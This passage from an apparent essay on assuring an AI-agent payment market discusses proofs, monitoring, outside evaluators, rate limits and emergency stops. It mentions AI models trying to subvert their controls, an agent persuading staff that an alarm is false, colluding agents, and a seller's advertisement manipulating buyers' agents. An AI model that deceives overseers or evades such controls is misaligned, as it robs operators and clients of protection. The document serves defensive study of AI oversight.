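| Real clients and sellers behave differently from those in the tests | Undercutting | Staged deployment |
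| Thefts happen that the operator's records do not show | Undermining | Incident reports |
| Someone could steal in a way that nobody has thought of | Undercutting | None |

Even if all the evidence is good, the operator's confidence can reach only 5|6.

The proof would show that the software never pays without an order signed by the client's agent and never exceeds the client's budget:

G ∀x ( paid(x) → signed(x) ∧ spent(x) ≤ budget(x) )

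Here x is a payment by the software, spent(x) is the client's total spending after that payment, and budget(x) is her budget. The proof removes a whole class of doubts about the code, for any number of payments. The Software Engineering Institute's *Perfect Argument — Imperfect World* (2015) explains how to place such a proof inside an eliminative argument, where people can still question the claim, the evidence and the inferences. In this market, a seller could write an advertisement that persuades every client's agent to order a worthless report for 50 dollars. The seller would collect 5,000 dollars even though every order carried a valid signature and the proof still held.

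Monitoring can check the assumptions that a proof depends on, but only those that somebody has written down. The operator can regularly compare the running software with the verified version and check that nobody has changed which keys can sign orders. It is harder to check that a buyer's agent and a seller do not secretly belong to the same person. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) propose giving each agent an identifier that works like a number plate. It reveals nothing about the owner to ordinary trading partners, but a registry can use it to trace the agent to a legally responsible person. The registry would also have to keep track of agents that their owners copy or merge. The registry would help most after a theft, since a thief could still register an agent in the name of someone she has paid.

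Outsiders using a different AI model should look for ways clients could be cheated, so that the search does not share the designers' blind spots. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) cites earlier research showing that diverse evidence may not give independent support. If the same AI model helped write the specification, searched it for loopholes and now monitors the payments, one misunderstanding could go undetected at all three stages.

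Outsiders also need access. In November 2026 OpenAI arranged for staff from four organisations to carry out assessments to complement its safety cases. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months inside the company investigating whether AI models try to subvert the controls on them. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the gaps affect its conclusions. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx, who objects that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied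 that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. The market's clients should likewise ask what the searchers could not examine.

### Raising the stakes in stages

No test fully reproduces real clients and sellers, so the operator might limit total deposits to $10,000 at first, then raise the limit to $100,000 and finally to $1 million. An early failure would lose little money, and the operator would learn how agents behave when real money is involved.

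A patient thief can defeat this plan. Someone who finds a loophole at the 10,000-dollar stage can use it immediately or wait for the next stage, when it will be worth ten times as much. If she cares only about her average gain, waiting is better as long as the loophole has more than a 10 per cent chance of surviving to the next stage. If the operator doubled the deposits at each stage instead, waiting would be better only if that chance were above 50 per cent. Reaching 1 million dollars would then take seven increases instead of two, and each stage would need a serious new search, because otherwise the loophole would almost certainly survive.

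Evidence from an early stage may also not apply to a later one. The record-keeping method in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* does not allow evidence from one deployment to count towards another. Applied strictly, this rule would leave the operator with no evidence about how the system works with 100 clients until 100 clients had joined. A reasonable compromise is to use evidence from earlier stages to support claims about the software but not about how much effort thieves will make.

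Incident reports, including those from other platforms, show where the case is wrong. Trail of Bits reports that attackers drained Hundred Finance, a cryptocurrency lending platform, through a rounding error in 2023. Attackers then used the same flaw against several other platforms, including Sonne Finance in 2024. An operator that read the first report and searched its own code for the flaw could have avoided the later loss. Trail of Bits therefore advises platforms to revise their tests after every new kind of attack.

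A lack of reports is weaker evidence. A client whose agent spent 50 dollars on a worthless report may not notice, or may not bother to complain. If each victim has only a 10 per cent chance of reporting a theft, the chance that 20 thefts produce no reports is

0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12

or about 12 per cent. Hadfield and colleagues suggest that AI companies publish regular "model deployment cards", perhaps every quarter, recording how their models behave in use, including attempts to cheat or collude. Blocked attempts are worth reporting as well. One of thezvi's criticisms of OpenAI's guidelines is that they don't count an attempt as an incident from the moment it begins, even if something prevents it from succeeding.

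### Limiting what a theft can cost

All this evidence concerns whether a theft will happen. The operator can also limit how much a thief could take, which helps even against a loophole that nobody has found. Trail of Bits recommends such secondary controls because even carefully verified software carries some risk.

A rate limit caps how much money can leave in a given time. If at most a fraction r of the deposits can leave per hour, and the operator stops a theft within t hours of its start, the loss L satisfies

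L ≤ r × t

With a limit of 1 per cent an hour and a stop within two hours, the market can lose at most 2 per cent of its 1 million dollars, or 20,000 dollars. The bound does not depend on how the thief got in. At Kelp DAO, where the theft took a single transaction, such a limit would at least have slowed the attacker.

If the software resets its count of withdrawals at the start of each clock hour, a thief can take 1 per cent at 10:59, another at 11:00 and a third at 12:00, for a total of 3 per cent in 61 minutes. To get the 2 per cent bound, the operator has to limit withdrawals over every 60-minute period, whenever it begins. The limit must also cover every way for money to leave, including refunds and the operator's own fees. These requirements concern a small piece of software, so they are a good subject for a formal proof.

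Stopping the theft in time is harder to guarantee. If it starts at 8 p.m. on a Friday and nobody notices until 8 a.m. on Monday, 60 per cent of the money could be gone. A thief who takes only 500 dollars a day may never set off an alarm, and after 100 days will have taken 5 per cent.

OpenAI has published target times for stopping its training runs. It aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern coming up, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). For a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A market that met both targets would lose at most 1 per cent after its monitors first detected a possible problem. But the monitoring adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

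Several other controls help in different ways:

- A delay holds each payment for, say, 24 hours. If the operator notices the theft in that time, it can cancel the payment and the client loses nothing. Changes to the rules need a delay too, because a thief who controls the settings could otherwise raise the hourly limit to 100 per cent.
- An emergency stop halts payments while people investigate. It works only if the designers have built in the power to use it, which some cryptocurrency platforms leave out so that no single party is in control.
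- Reversibility lets the operator take money back after a payment. Hadfield and colleagues warn that cryptocurrency payments lack it, and that strict limits on ordinary payments could push agents towards them. It also creates an opportunity for dishonest buyers, who could receive a translation and then reverse the payment.
- Insurance compensates clients but does not prevent the loss. Suppose an insurer covers 100 such markets, and each has a 1 per cent chance per year of losing 20,000 dollars. The average cost is 20,000 dollars a year in total. If all 100 run the same software, a thief who finds one loophole could cause 2 million dollars of losses in a day.

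### Where the limits fail

The 2 per cent bound applies to each theft, so if the operator restarts the market without finding the loophole, the thief can take another 2 per cent. The hourly withdrawal limit also applies to honest clients. If they all lost confidence at once, they would need at least 100 hours, or just over four days, to withdraw their money, and longer if a thief used up part of each hour's allowance.

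Someone could also abuse the emergency stop. If a rival could easily trigger a false alarm that closed the market for an hour, 24 alarms a day would keep it shut. The operator could make each stop expire after an hour unless two staff members renew it, but then a thief could resume after an hour by keeping those two from responding. Under OpenAI's guidelines, a training run instead pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. This makes sense for training, which can usually wait, but a hospital that buys urgent supplies through the market might suffer more from a day without payments than from the theft.

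The operator may lose the power to correct mistakes altogether. A thief could gain control of the mechanism that stops the market, or an AI agent could persuade the staff that an alarm was false. The market's success can have the same effect, because each hour of closure costs more as more businesses depend on it, which gives the operator a stronger reason to let a doubtful payment through.

An hourly limit offers no protection against some kinds of harm. If a client's agent sends confidential documents to a dishonest translator, one message is enough to do all the damage, and the disclosure cannot be undone. Hadfield and colleagues would require agents to provide more information before riskier acts, including making biological materials. For services like these, the operator would do better to refuse whatever it cannot certify.

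### A moderate sceptic and a strict one

A moderate sceptic doubts that any search can show the market has no loopholes. She could still use the market if its benefits outweighed the worst losses she thought likely. Suppose it saves its clients 100,000 dollars a year. Four thefts at the 2 per cent limit would cost 80,000 dollars, so the clients as a group would still gain overall, and insurance could spread the loss among them.

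She would want evidence that the limit and the stop work, which is easier to get than evidence that nobody can cheat. A proof could cover the code that enforces the hourly limit. Unannounced drills with fake thefts could measure how quickly the staff respond, though ten successful drills would still be consistent with a failure rate of about one in four. She might also insist that the operator keep irreversible services out of the market, and that deposits grow only after a named person has resolved each open doubt or accepted responsibility for it.

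A strict sceptic would object that the limits are also rules, so they may have loopholes too. The clock-hour mistake is an example, and an agent could deceive the staff who operate the stop. Good behaviour by each agent would not reassure the sceptic either. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) constructs pairs of agents that are each safe on every input when they act alone but unsafe when they exchange messages. It also treats a system of communicating agents as one larger agent, so its theorems about the limits of verifying a single agent also apply to the system.

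The standard in this objection is too high for one small market. The theorems show that no general method works for all agents, but the operator needs only an hourly limit that holds whatever the agents do. A mistake in that limit would be much easier to find than a mistake anywhere in the market. If the limit failed completely, the clients would lose $1 million, which is serious for them but no worse than many ordinary business failures.

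The strict sceptic has a better argument when there are many markets. If 10,000 markets used the same software and one loophole worked in all of them, losses of 2 per cent each would add up to 200 million dollars, even though every limit worked as designed. Ruling this out would require a limit on total losses, or at least a record of which markets share software and AI models. The operator of a single market can provide neither.
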